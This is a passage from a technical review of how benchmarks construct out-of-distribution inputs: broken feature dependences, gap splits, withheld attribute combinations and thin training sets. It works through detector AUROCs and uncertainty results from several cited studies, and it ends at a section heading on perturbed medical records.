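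In an ID input, a is z plus noise, so the violation is the noise, with variance σ². In an OOD input, a is a value z′ from elsewhere plus noise, so the violation is z′ − z plus noise, with variance 1 + 1 + σ² = 2 + σ².

The detector uses |r| as its score, so its AUROC is the probability that |r| is larger for a random OOD input than for a random ID input. If U and V are independent standard normal variables, the OOD violation is distributed like √(2 + σ²)·U and the ID violation like σV. The OOD input therefore scores higher when |V/U| is less than √(2 + σ²)/σ. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, for which the probability of |V/U| < k is (2/π)·arctan k. This gives

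AUROC = (2/π)·arctan(√(2 + σ²)/σ)

With several added features, the natural score is the sum of the squared violations. If the added features and their violations are all independent, the AUROC follows from an F distribution, the distribution of a ratio of two such sums. At σ = 0.5 the OOD variance is nine times the ID variance, so the AUROC is p = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for two added features and 3p² − 2p³ = 0.972 for four.

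| Noise σ | Added features | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.795 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.972 | 0.90 |

With one added feature and σ = 0.5, even a detector that uses the exact rule misses about half of the OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Many of those inputs barely break the rule because the replacement value happened to be close to the value it replaced. About 26% of OOD inputs violate the rule by less than one standard deviation of the noise. They still count as OOD because the labels are based on how the evaluator made an input, not on how unusual it turned out to be.

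Real data will depart from these assumptions. Abalone, one of the four datasets, records the sex of each shellfish in three columns of zeros and ones, and a combination that includes such a column is far from Gaussian. Added features can also share an original feature. Their violations are then correlated, and each added feature contributes less than the table suggests.

The rule-based detector is also slightly suboptimal. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) propose yardsticks of this kind for outliers that an evaluator generates from a known distribution. They call these yardsticks "ideal scorings" because they use the true probability densities and so have no estimation error. One divides the density of outliers by the density of regular inputs, each weighted by how common its group is. Another uses only the density of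 regular inputs, which is closer to what a detector can learn without examples of outliers.

Under the Gaussian assumptions above, with one added feature and σ = 0.5, the density ratio reaches an AUROC of about 0.82, slightly above the rule-based detector's 0.795. The density of regular inputs does worse because it also changes with harmless variation in all the other features. With eleven independent original features, its AUROC is about 0.93 at σ = 0.1, 0.86 at σ = 0.2 and 0.70 at σ = 0.5. For Gaussian data, ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance, so a Mahalanobis detector with a perfectly estimated covariance matrix has the same AUROCs.

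### Noise also shrinks the blind spot

Without noise in the added feature, extra training data never shrink a linear model's blind spot. Any such noise changes this, because the feature then varies slightly on its own and the data give some information about the effect of that variation.

In the three-feature example, noise raises the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix from 0 to about 0.005 for σ = 0.1, 0.02 for σ = 0.2 and 0.12 for σ = 0.5. The loss now rises in that direction, but less steeply than in the others. If the target has noise with standard deviation τ, ordinary least squares on n examples estimates the weight of the added feature with a standard error of about τ/(σ√n). A violation of size r therefore adds an uncertainty of about |r|τ/(σ√n) to the prediction.

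For τ = 1 and a violation of 1.5, this is 0.47 when σ = 0.1 and the dataset has 1,000 examples. It falls to 0.09 if σ rises to 0.5, and to 0.05 if σ stays at 0.1 and the dataset grows to 100,000 examples. The model gradually learns to ignore the added feature because it carries no information beyond the two originals.

Increasing σ makes violations harder to distinguish from ordinary variation and also makes the predictions for OOD inputs less underdetermined, but the OOD labels stay the same. With a large dataset and σ = 0.5, a detector that measured underdetermination perfectly would report very little of it, and the benchmark could count that as a failure.

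Noise also makes the local-ensemble score more sensitive to its cut-off m. In the three-feature example with σ = 0.5, the score reaches an AUROC of 0.80 with m = 2, where the direction of the dependence still counts as flat, but only 0.5 with m = 3.

### When the added feature does not matter

The recipe picks i and j at random, so it may pick two features unrelated to the target. In a linear model without noise, the undetermined direction still exists, because it depends only on the inputs. The local-ensemble score at a broken input is therefore as high as it would be if the two features determined the target.

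If the features are irrelevant and training starts from small weights, gradient descent leaves a small weight on the added feature, so replacing its value hardly changes the prediction. If the features matter, the minimum-size solution spreads substantial weight over all three, as in the three-feature example, and replacing the added feature changes the prediction a lot.

The benchmark labels both kinds of input OOD. An evaluator could separate them by recording how much the trained model's prediction changes in step 8 and reporting AUROC separately for inputs with large and small changes. A detector that responds only to inputs with large changes might be more useful than its overall AUROC suggests, depending on which inputs it is supposed to flag.

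### Simple detectors that fail, and why

Without noise, the covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, so the standard Mahalanobis distance is undefined, although it should otherwise suit this task well. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The resulting distance gives no weight to the only direction in which the OOD inputs are unusual.

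In the three-feature example, the pseudo-inverse gives the ordinary input (1, 1, 1.41) a distance of 1.41 and the broken input (1, 1, −0.7) a distance of only 0.36. Over the whole benchmark, with these three Gaussian features, the AUROC would be about 0.42, which is worse than chance. This is because the added feature normally moves together with its sources, and inputs that break this pattern are on average closer to the centre along the remaining directions.

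An easy fix is to add 0.01 to every eigenvalue before inverting, which raises the distance of the broken input to about 15 and hardly changes that of the ordinary one. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code avoids the problem because its reconstruction error is exactly the part that the pseudo-inverse discards.

Nearest-neighbour distance misses a single violation in a dataset with many features, because ordinary differences in the other features hide it. Adding more dependent features helps, because they then make up a larger share of the total distance.

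Using the network's hidden layers does not guarantee better detection. The violation will hardly show there if the network has learned to give the added feature little weight, but it may be clearer there than in the inputs if the network relies heavily on the feature.

### The comparison on four datasets

Madras and colleagues ran the benchmark on the Boston, Diabetes, Abalone and WineQuality datasets. They compared the local-ensemble score with three nearest-neighbour baselines, which measure the distance from a test input to the closest input in an ID validation set. The first baseline compares the inputs themselves, the second compares the concatenated activations of all hidden layers, and the third compares the activations of the final hidden layer.

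On WineQuality, they report that local ensembles outperformed all three baselines for every number of added features and were fairly robust to noise. They call the results on the other three datasets qualitatively similar. They present the AUROC values only as curves, so the size of the advantage is harder than its direction to compare with the values calculated above.

The revision keeps this experiment's recipe, noise levels, baselines and claims, but replaces the term "extrapolation" with "underspecification" throughout, including in the name of the score. The new term fits this benchmark better because every feature of an OOD input stays within its usual range.

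The result is not very surprising, because the construction closely matches what the score measures. In a linear model without noise, with independent x[i] and x[j], the local-ensemble score equals |r|/√2 for every β. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as the rule-based detector does, without being given the rule, and a linear model would reach an AUROC of 1 by construction. The experiment adds evidence that the idea also works in small neural networks, whose flat directions may not correspond as closely to relations between features.

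A network with 12 inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 100 units has 2,461 parameters. Madras and colleagues ran the Lanczos iteration for up to 2,000 steps and used the last result, so a full run would leave only about 460 directions to count as flat. They did not tune this number separately for each noise level. The score was not certain to work under these conditions, but it did well.

The choice of baselines is a more serious limitation. Madras and colleagues left out methods that require special training, such as Bayesian networks, because their own method works on any trained model. But a Mahalanobis distance or a linear autoencoder computed from the inputs also leaves the model unchanged, so this reason does not exclude either one. The added dependence is linear, which is what these detectors are designed to find. Without noise, either should separate the groups almost perfectly if the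 user handles the zero eigenvalue properly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that local ensembles detect broken linear relations better than nearest-neighbour distance does, but it does not show whether they beat the simplest suitable alternatives.

A nonlinear relation, such as an added feature equal to the product x[i]·x[j], would make a stronger test. A linear autoencoder could not represent this rule. The training data would fully determine a linear model's weights on the three features, so only a more flexible model would have a blind spot there.

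### Dependency anomalies in ADBench

Anomaly detection research uses a similar construction for a different purpose. An anomaly detector looks for unusual rows in a table and usually has no predictive model to protect. Steinbuss and Böhm wanted outliers of a known type, because real benchmark datasets mix several types of outlier and their labels do not distinguish between them.

The joint density of continuous features is the product of their marginal densities and a copula density, which contains all the dependence between the features. One method estimates each marginal distribution from the regular rows of a real dataset and estimates the copula with a "vine", which builds a complicated dependence out of relations between pairs. Sampling from the full model gives artificial regular rows. Replacing the copula with independence and sampling again gives "dependency outliers", whose features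 each look normal but are unrelated to one another.

The artificial regular rows were reasonably realistic. Steinbuss and Böhm trained a random forest to separate them from real outliers, and on real data it did not do much worse than a forest trained on real regular rows.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) used this construction in a much larger comparison, *ADBench*, and called the resulting outliers "dependency anomalies". They discarded the original anomalies of 47 tabular datasets, generated regular rows and dependency anomalies from each, and tested 14 detectors that use no labels. They left out ten other datasets derived from images and text, partly because fitting a vine to so many features takes a lot of computation.

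The differences from the simulated-features benchmark affect how one should read the results:

| | Simulated features | Dependency anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the dependence | Added by the evaluator | Estimated from real data |
| Relations broken | Only those of the added features | All of them |
| Exact rule available | Yes | As a fitted copula |
| Predictive model | Yes | No |
| Detectors compared | Local ensembles and nearest neighbours | General anomaly detectors |

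Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than local ensembles in the first benchmark, but on ADBench's dependency anomalies it was the best of the 14 detectors, followed by the local outlier factor. This is probably partly because ADBench breaks every relation at once. In the calculation for σ = 0.5, breaking ten independent relations instead of one would raise the AUROC of the rule-based detector from 0.795 to 0.999. A nearest-neighbour detector benefits too, because many features now add to its distance. ADBench also includes no detector that uses the gradients of a predictive model, so the two rankings do not contradict each other.

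Han and colleagues also tested 16 methods that train on labelled anomalies, and most of them did worse on dependency anomalies than the nearest-neighbour detector did without labels. They suggest that a partial set of labelled anomalies cannot capture all the characteristics of the type. A row can break the relations between features in many ways, and the labelled examples cover only some of them.

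Detectors that treat each feature separately are at a clear disadvantage on dependency anomalies. Han and colleagues list three such detectors among the fastest methods, including HBOS, which builds one histogram per feature. If a detector's score is a sum of one term per feature, the average score is the same for regular rows and dependency anomalies, because each feature has the same marginal distribution in both groups.

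In another experiment, Han and colleagues added columns of random noise until they made up as much as half of the features. The AUROC of methods without full labels fell by up to 10%. The experiment used the datasets' original anomalies, so it does not directly measure the effect on detecting broken dependences, but it supports the concern that irrelevant features can make a small violation harder for distance-based methods to detect.

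### Neighbourhood size and the type of break

The earlier study by Steinbuss and Böhm gave less favourable results for some of the same detectors. It used 19 real datasets as templates and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. On dependency outliers, a local outlier factor that compares each row with only five neighbours did best overall. Three other methods scored close to 0: the local outlier factor with 100 neighbours, a weighted nearest-neighbour distance with 100 neighbours, and the isolation forest, which makes random splits on single features and measures how quickly they isolate a row.

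The number of neighbours may explain why nearest-neighbour distance did badly here but well in ADBench, where Han and colleagues used default settings. A hundred neighbours cover a wide area, in which x[i] and x[j] vary so much that the expected value of a dependent feature is unclear. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different measures and datasets.

Steinbuss and Böhm warn that an outlier generator can favour detectors built on the same assumptions. For example, a detector that models the data with a vine copula has an obvious advantage on outliers made by breaking a vine copula. They suggest leaving such detectors out of the comparison. The same concern applies to a benchmark that breaks linear relations and tests detectors of linear relations.

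They also point out that there are infinitely many ways to break a dependence, and complete independence is only one. If the evaluator flips the sign of z in the simulated-features benchmark instead of drawing a new value, a symmetric marginal distribution stays the same, but the violation has variance 4 + σ². At σ = 0.5, this raises the AUROC of the rule-based detector from 0.795 to 0.849. Weakening the relation only slightly could instead make the task almost impossible. An AUROC for "broken dependence" therefore means little without a description of how the dependence was broken.

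### Recent benchmarks

*Measuring the Dependency Gap* (2026) provides a useful check on such constructions. It examines how researchers judge whether generated tabular data resemble real data. One common test trains a classifier to tell the two apart and treats its failure as a sign of realism. The paper applied this test to a deliberately bad generator that samples every feature independently, which destroys all dependence between features. With a linear classifier, the generator still scored between 0.978 and 0.998, where higher means harder to tell from real data, and the classifier's AUROC was about 0.5.

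A linear classifier misses the dependence because a weighted sum of features has the same average with or without it. The paper replaces the linear classifier with XGBoost, which combines decision trees and can use interactions between features. The same pair of classifiers could check a blind-spot benchmark. If a linear classifier cannot separate the ID from the OOD test inputs but a tree-based one can, the evaluator has probably broken the dependence without noticeably shifting the individual features.

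In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) use broken dependence to train detectors as well as to test them. The detectors are networks that take a whole training set as input and return outlier probabilities for new rows, without further training on that dataset. They learn from many artificial datasets with labelled outliers. One type of outlier breaks the dependence in a copula. Another, the "structural" type, comes from a simulated causal system in which the researchers cut or reverse some causal links.

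To see whether the types differ, they trained FoMo-0D, an existing network of this kind, on one type at a time and measured its average AUROC on each type.

| Detector | Copula dependence outliers | Structural outliers |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-0D trained on copula dependence outliers | 0.994 | 0.759 |
| FoMo-0D trained on structural outliers | 0.785 | 0.981 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.849 | 0.980 |
| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.964 |

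The network trained on copula dependence outliers was given many labelled examples of this type, so its 0.994 is closer to an ideal score than to what a general detector can achieve. It does show that almost all of these outliers can be distinguished from regular rows, so the other detectors' low scores were avoidable. But the network transferred poorly to structural outliers, which also violate relations between features. It scored 0.759 on them, well below both simple detectors.

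The isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, so it tends to find rows with extreme values. It did far better on structural outliers than on copula ones, which suggests that some of the structural outliers had extreme values. Ding and colleagues note that structural outliers may or may not have them, since changing a causal link affects every variable downstream. A benchmark that cuts causal links can therefore test for unusual values as well as broken dependence, unless its designers restore each feature's marginal distribution afterwards.

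## Blind spots made by withholding data

An evaluator can also create a blind spot by removing examples from the training set and testing on them. The removed examples are real and keep their labels, so the evaluator can measure how wrong the model is, which isn't possible for inputs with replaced feature values because they have no known correct answer. However, the evaluator is less certain that supervision is missing, because a model may predict correctly in a region with no training examples, as the networks of Plumb and colleagues did for a group of images withheld from training.

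### Gaps in the range of a feature

The simplest version has a single feature. Madras and colleagues drew training inputs x from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, with the target sin 4x plus noise, and considered test inputs from −3 to 4. They trained 20 small networks of the same design, which disagreed most below −1 and above 2. The networks agreed more in the gap between 0 and 1, so Madras and colleagues expected inputs there to be harder to detect.

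A gap leaves less room for disagreement than the region beyond the data because the training data constrain the target from both sides. Suppose the target's slope never exceeds S in size. At a distance d beyond the last training input, the target can have moved up or down by up to Sd, so its possible values span 2Sd. In the middle of a gap of width w, where the target has values a and b at the edges, the possible values span only Sw − |b − a|. For sin 4x, S is 4 and the values at the edges of the inner gap are 0 and −0.76, which gives a span of about 3.2. At the ends of the test range, two units beyond the data, the span is 16.

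A single AUROC can hide a failure in the gap between 0 and 1. The local-ensemble score achieved an AUROC above 0.9 on this task, but if the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the untrained range, only a fifth of them lie in that gap. A detector that ranked every outer input above every ID input, but separated gap inputs from ID inputs no better than chance, would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

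### Gap splits of real datasets

Evaluators usually test regression models on randomly held-out rows, which lie among the training rows and so don't show how the model behaves in a gap in the training data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed gap splits instead. The evaluator sorts the rows by one feature, trains on the two outer thirds and tests on the middle third. Repeating this for each of a dataset's D features gives D splits.

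The experiments compared four approximations to a Bayesian neural network on nine standard datasets. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, while the full-covariance version allows the weights to be correlated. The other two methods use the Laplace approximation. One samples networks from it directly, and the other linearises the network's output before sampling.

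The measure was the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the correct answer. It is higher when predictions are accurate and falls steeply when a model is confident and wrong. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on the naval dataset, which concerns ship propulsion.

| Method | Standard splits | Gap splits |
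|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.48 | −260 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 5.79 | −385 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Sampled Laplace | 3.19 | 2.20 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −15.7 |

The mean-field method did well on random test rows but far worse in the gaps, where it was no better than a single network. If its predicted spread was the same in both tests and matched its errors on the random rows, the drop of 391 in its score means typical errors in the gaps were about 28 times the predicted standard deviation. With ReLU units, the more common choice, the mean-field score fell to −1,962.

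Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace was the only method to do well on the standard splits and avoid catastrophic failure on the gap splits. Its score of −15.7 on the naval gap splits was still far from good, and two other methods scored about 2.2 there. But those two fitted the data much less well on the standard splits, so their uncertainty did not depend on whether an input fell in a gap. Linearised Laplace also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of weights.

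Energy was the only other dataset on which the mean-field method failed badly. It averaged −100 there with the same network design, against −6.5 for linearised Laplace. The standard error of that −100 was about 60, which suggests that a few of the gaps account for most of the low average. On the other seven datasets the two methods performed about equally well, so those gap splits revealed little.

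### Why independent weights miss a gap

Foong and colleagues trace the failure to the assumption that the weights are independent. Take a network with one hidden layer whose output is y = Σᵢ Wᵢφ(aᵢ) + b, where φ(a) = max(0, a) is the ReLU function and each aᵢ is a linear function of the input x. If the input weights are fixed and the output weights Wᵢ are independent, the variance of the output is

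Var[y(x)] = Σᵢ Var[Wᵢ]·φ(aᵢ)² + Var[b]

Each φ(aᵢ)² is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex, and between two points a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The model's uncertainty inside a gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two edges, however wide the gap is.

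Correlated weights would add terms Cov[Wᵢ, Wⱼ]·φ(aᵢ)φ(aⱼ), which can make the variance rise in the middle of the gap. A one-unit network shows why the correlation is needed. Let y = s·max(0, x − k), and suppose the training data require y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The settings k = 0 with s = 1 and k = 0.5 with s = 2 both fit, and they predict 0.5 and 0 at the midpoint. But if k and s vary independently, k = 0 can occur with s = 2, which gives 2 at x = 1 instead of 1. With independent parameters, predictions can vary in the gap only if the fit at its edges gets worse, so training shrinks the variances instead.

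The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and fixed input weights. In a one-dimensional experiment, the variance was also convex when the input weights had independent distributions instead of fixed values. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but much more accurate way to sample the weights, showed greater uncertainty in the gap of a similar task, so the failure came from the approximation, not the network.

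### Choosing a feature that matters

A gap in a feature that has no effect on the target need not make any prediction uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung et al., 2020) therefore makes gaps only in features that correlate strongly with the target. It uses six gaps in three datasets, which cover Boston house prices, concrete strength and yacht resistance.

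They also changed the measure. A model that happens to guess the values in a gap can have a high log-likelihood without being any less certain there. Thakur and colleagues instead compared the model's average uncertainty inside and outside the gap, leaving out the noise in the targets. The table gives the relative change, where a positive number means more uncertainty in the gap. (Their printed formula divides by the uncertainty inside the gap, which could never give more than 100%, so the reported values presumably divide by the uncertainty outside it.)

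| Gap | Trained ensemble | Gaussian process | Dropout | Neural linear model | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number (a measure of speed) | 27% | 72% | −52% | 24% | 59% |
| Concrete, cement | 121% | 76% | 7% | −6% | 56% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | 163% | 119% | 12% | 4.5% | 416% |
| Boston, rooms per dwelling (RM) | −6% | −16% | −16% | −7% | −11% |
| Boston, share of lower-status residents | 19% | −2% | −12% | −6% | 29% |
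| Boston, pupils per teacher | 40% | 18% | −5% | −4% | 61% |

Dropout estimates uncertainty by switching off random units while making predictions. A neural linear model applies Bayesian linear regression to the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. Thakur and colleagues propose LUNA, which trains that hidden layer with many output heads, rewarding them for fitting the data and penalising them for having similar slopes. It then discards the heads and runs the regression.

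In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Lorsung (2021) uses a lenient rule that counts a gap as detected when the change is at least one standard deviation above zero. By that rule, LUNA and the trained ensemble each detected five gaps, the Gaussian process four and the neural linear model one. The comparison somewhat favours LUNA because Thakur and colleagues chose its settings partly by how much the heads differed from one another, but chose the other methods' settings by how well those methods fitted validation data from outside the gap.

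None of the nine methods they tested detected the gap in RM, and all nine were on average less uncertain inside it than outside. One likely reason is that a gap split removes a third of the rows, not a third of the range. In a bell-shaped distribution, the middle third of the rows lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the mean, so the gap is narrow and lies where the data were densest. The rows outside it include the rare extremes at both ends, where high uncertainty is warranted. The prediction errors fit this explanation. The trained ensemble's typical error rose only from 2.78 outside the RM gap to 3.04 inside it, compared with 4.44 to 7.49 for superplasticizer.

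Choosing features by correlation can also make the gap easier to predict across. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes a relationship, so if a feature is strongly correlated, a straight line across the gap may work well. On the yacht data, the ensemble's error was lower inside the gap (0.40) than outside it (0.84), even though its uncertainty was higher inside. Dropout's error rose from 0.89 outside the same gap to 6.78 inside it, while its uncertainty fell by half. The same gap can therefore greatly increase one model's error without increasing another's, even when both are trained on the same rows.

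The same approach works for images. Thakur and colleagues trained a LUNA model to estimate the ages of actors from photographs, leaving out everyone between 30 and 40, so the gap was in the target rather than in a feature. Compared with the training images, uncertainty was 27% higher on the missing age group and 2% higher on new images of the other ages. When they trained on men only, uncertainty was 168% higher for women and 14% higher for new images of men. The average error differed much less, at 11.8 years for women and 10.2 for men.

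### Missing combinations of attributes

A training set can include every value of every attribute and still lack some of their combinations. Madras and colleagues built such a case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. They chose one annotation as the label and another as a misleading attribute, and trained a classifier only on images where the two agreed. If the label is "male" and the attribute is "eyeglasses", the training set contains men with glasses and women without them. The blind spot is men without glasses and women with them.

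The experiment had four versions, each pairing a label ("male" or "attractive") with an attribute (eyeglasses or a hat). The researchers chose these labels because they are hard to predict and depend on the whole image instead of one small area. The four classifiers had error rates of 1% to 6% on new images where label and attribute agreed, and 90% to 98% where they disagreed.

Guessing would produce an error rate of 50%, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain these classifiers' errors. Because there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer on an image where label and attribute disagree matches the attribute. The "male" classifier with a 98% error rate had in effect learned to detect glasses. A rule based on gender would also have fit the training data, but training favoured the one based on glasses. If networks with other random seeds learned the same rule, a trained ensemble would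 agree on the wrong answer even though the data don't favour it over the right one.

The detectors had to separate 500 images where label and attribute agreed from 500 where they disagreed. The table gives their AUROC.

| Detector | Male / eyeglasses | Male / hat | Attractive / eyeglasses | Attractive / hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
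| Nearest neighbour, all hidden layers | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbour, last hidden layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

Madras and colleagues report that their method performed best in most settings. If we take the better of its two variants on each task, it scores highest on three of the four, although the samples are too small to establish differences of 0.01. But the better variant changes from task to task, and a user without labelled OOD images would not know which to choose. Averaged over the four tasks, the loss-gradient variant scores 0.59, MaxProb 0.58 and the prediction-gradient variant 0.50.

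A score below 0.5 means the alarm misleads anyone who relies on it. In the "attractive" tasks, MaxProb and the loss-gradient variant tended to rate images the classifier got wrong as safer than those it got right. Reversing the ranking would help in those tasks but hurt in the "male" tasks, so it is not a general solution.

Madras and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss may help explain why results differed between tasks. Estimating more eigenvectors improved the results on male/eyeglasses and attractive/hat, the two tasks where local ensembles had a statistically significant lead, but not consistently on the other two. The classifiers for those other tasks also had larger negative eigenvalues relative to their positive ones, so their training may have stopped too far from a minimum of the loss for the method to work properly.

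A detector could also do well on the test set without detecting unusual combinations. The set contains equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing images, but this does not balance the four combinations of attributes. If glasses are rare, most of the agreeing images in the male/eyeglasses task show women without glasses, and most of the disagreeing images show men without glasses. A detector could then do well simply by giving higher scores to men. Using equal numbers of all four combinations would remove this problem, because half of the people in each group of images would be men and half would wear glasses.

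In the CelebA task, the attribute matches the label in every training image. An evaluator can vary the strength of such a correlation by using animals and backgrounds. Suppose there are four kinds of animal and four backgrounds. If each animal appears in training on a different background, the training set covers four of the 16 combinations and withholds 12, and the background alone predicts the animal perfectly. With two backgrounds per animal and two animals per background, a classifier that uses only the background is right half the time. With three of each, it is right a third of the time. The more backgrounds each animal appears on, the more training forces the model to rely on the animal.

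The blind spot remains even when each animal appears on three backgrounds. A model could still use the background to rule out the one animal that never appears on it, then distinguish only among the other three. This rule fits all the training images and is wrong on every withheld combination. The number of backgrounds per animal is therefore a useful difficulty setting, because it controls how much the model gains from the shortcut while the evaluator still knows exactly which combinations are missing.

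### Thin sets in a larger space

A training set may also occupy only a thin slice of the space, with almost everything around it empty. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, provide three small tasks of this kind in a software package of the same name:

- **Line.** Two groups of points lie along a line in a plane, and the target depends only on the position along the line.
- **Displaced circle.** The points lie on a wavy ring with nothing inside it, and the target depends only on the position along the ring.
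- **Constant feature.** The points come from a ten-dimensional normal distribution, except that one feature always has the same value.

Any input off the line or the ring, or with a different value of the constant feature, counts as OOD. The package converts each detector's score into a percentile among validation inputs and maps the percentiles, so that different detectors can be compared. Krumbiegel and colleagues judge the maps by eye and give no numerical scores for these tasks.

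| Detector | Line | Displaced circle | Constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Two blurred patches | Accepts the whole interior | Fails |
| Mahalanobis distance | Very good | Fails | Fails |
| Local outlier factor | Very good, but splits the line in two | Very good | Better, but still fails |
| Gaussian process | Good | Good | Good |
| Autoencoder with a one-number code | Good | Weak | Weak |
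| The same, with rescaled errors | Better | Better, but not sufficient | Close to ideal |

A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance cannot represent some data shapes, such as a circle. The distance is smallest at the mean of the training data, which for a circle is the empty centre. The detector therefore rates the centre as the most normal point, even though it is far from all the data.

Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute the failure of the Mahalanobis distance on the constant feature to the number of dimensions, but ten dimensions are not many for this method. A numerical cause seems more likely, because a pseudo-inverse would ignore the constant feature, just as it ignores the violation of a noiseless added feature.

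Rescaling the reconstruction errors improved the autoencoder's results. Nine features vary freely, and a code of one number cannot represent them all, so the ordinary reconstruction error is large for every input. The error on the constant feature, however, is normally almost zero. A Mahalanobis distance compares each error with its usual size, so even a small change in the constant feature stands out. A code of two or eight numbers gave much better results on the line and the circle.

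The Gaussian process did well on all three tasks, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Krumbiegel and colleagues had to run the ten-dimensional task on a subsample.

### Training a detector on artificial OOD inputs

A detector can also learn from both ID and OOD examples if someone supplies the OOD inputs. Krumbiegel and colleagues tested several ways to generate them. Random noise is the simplest, but some of it falls among the ID inputs, and a classifier trained on it failed to find the constant feature.

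A more targeted approach starts with points similar to the training data and moves each one in the direction that most increases a detector's reconstruction error. If the step is too small, the artificial points overlap with real ones, and if it is too large, the detector learns a boundary far outside the data. A method called t-poking adjusts the step during training. It shrinks the step whenever the detector fails a check, such as an average confidence of at least 0.95 on ID inputs, and otherwise enlarges it.

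Some overlap remains, so they also give each artificial point x a weight:

w(x) = 1 − f_ID(x)/max(f_ID(x), f_OOD(x))

Here f_ID and f_OOD are the probability densities of the real and artificial inputs. A point has zero weight if real inputs are at least as dense there as artificial ones, and a weight of 0.75 if real inputs are a quarter as dense.

They also tested the weighting on atmospheric aerosol data, using inputs with independently drawn features as the clear OOD cases. An autoencoder trained without artificial OOD inputs already separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its confidence on ID inputs was too low. Training with weighted artificial inputs slightly lowered the AUROC but made the confidence values much more accurate.

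### Whether an empty stretch is a blind spot

The line task and a gap split both have two groups of training inputs with an empty stretch between them. Krumbiegel and colleagues' ideal reference detector counts the whole line as ID, because a model may be able to interpolate between the groups. A gap split counts the same kind of stretch as the blind spot. Krumbiegel and colleagues call the local outlier factor too conservative because it treats the two groups as separate, whereas a gap split rewards a detector for doing so.

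Two artificial datasets from Thakur and colleagues show that training data cannot determine which model is right in a gap between training inputs. Both have training inputs from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and noise with a standard deviation of 3. The target is x³ in one dataset and x³ + 20·exp(−x²)·sin(10x) in the other. The extra term is at most 0.37 at the edges of the gap, far too small to detect through the noise, but it is 19.5 at x = 0.15. The two training sets are therefore practically indistinguishable, yet a model that continues the cubic curve through the gap is right for the first target and badly wrong for the second.

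Whether a gap is labelled ID or OOD depends on how fast the target is assumed to change. In the calculation for the sine task, the possible values in the middle of a gap span Sw − |b − a|. If the slope limit S is small enough to keep that span within the error a user can tolerate, the data determine the prediction closely enough for the gap to be ID for practical purposes. Krumbiegel and colleagues assume that S is this small, whereas a gap split is based on the assumption that S is too large for the data to determine the prediction.

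Treating points away from the line as a blind spot also depends on an assumption. Lorsung gives an example with two features in which the target is x1³. A Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel is uncertain wherever there are no data. If the kernel encodes the knowledge that x2 has no effect, an unfamiliar value of x2 no longer raises the uncertainty. Similarly, if a user knew that only the position along phepy's line mattered, even for points away from it, those points would not be a blind spot. The reference detector assumes that the target behaves predictably along the line but makes no such assumption across it.

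These assumptions can also enter a detector's training. Krumbiegel and colleagues use the reference detector to decide where to move their artificial OOD points, so the points move away from the line rather than into the empty stretch along it. A classifier trained on these points therefore also learns the benchmark's assumption about interpolation.

Lorsung's own benchmark includes a similar choice. The training inputs lie between 1 and 2 units from the origin, leaving a hole in the middle, and the target is the distance from the origin. He uses a Gaussian process as the standard for good uncertainty. In one dimension, every method except dropout came close to the Gaussian process, but in three dimensions only LUNA did. A Gaussian process usually assumes a smooth target, but the target here comes to a sharp point at the origin. In one dimension, a cubic curve that matches the target's values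 and slopes at the edges of the hole would pass through 0.5 at the centre, where the true value is 0.

An evaluator can report a separate AUROC for inputs in the gap in the training data, alongside the one for inputs off the line, instead of settling the question with a single label. Reporting the gap's width and the model's error inside it would let readers judge whether a missed detection mattered.

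## Inputs perturbed by known amounts

An evaluator can also change only the test inputs and keep the training data and model fixed. If the evaluator controls the size of the change, that size sets the difficulty, and a good detector's AUROC should rise as the change grows. The evaluator doesn't need to retrain the model, so they can test it on hundreds of different perturbations. But the size of the change alone is weak evidence of whether the training data determine the prediction for the changed input.

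### Multiplying one feature of a medical record

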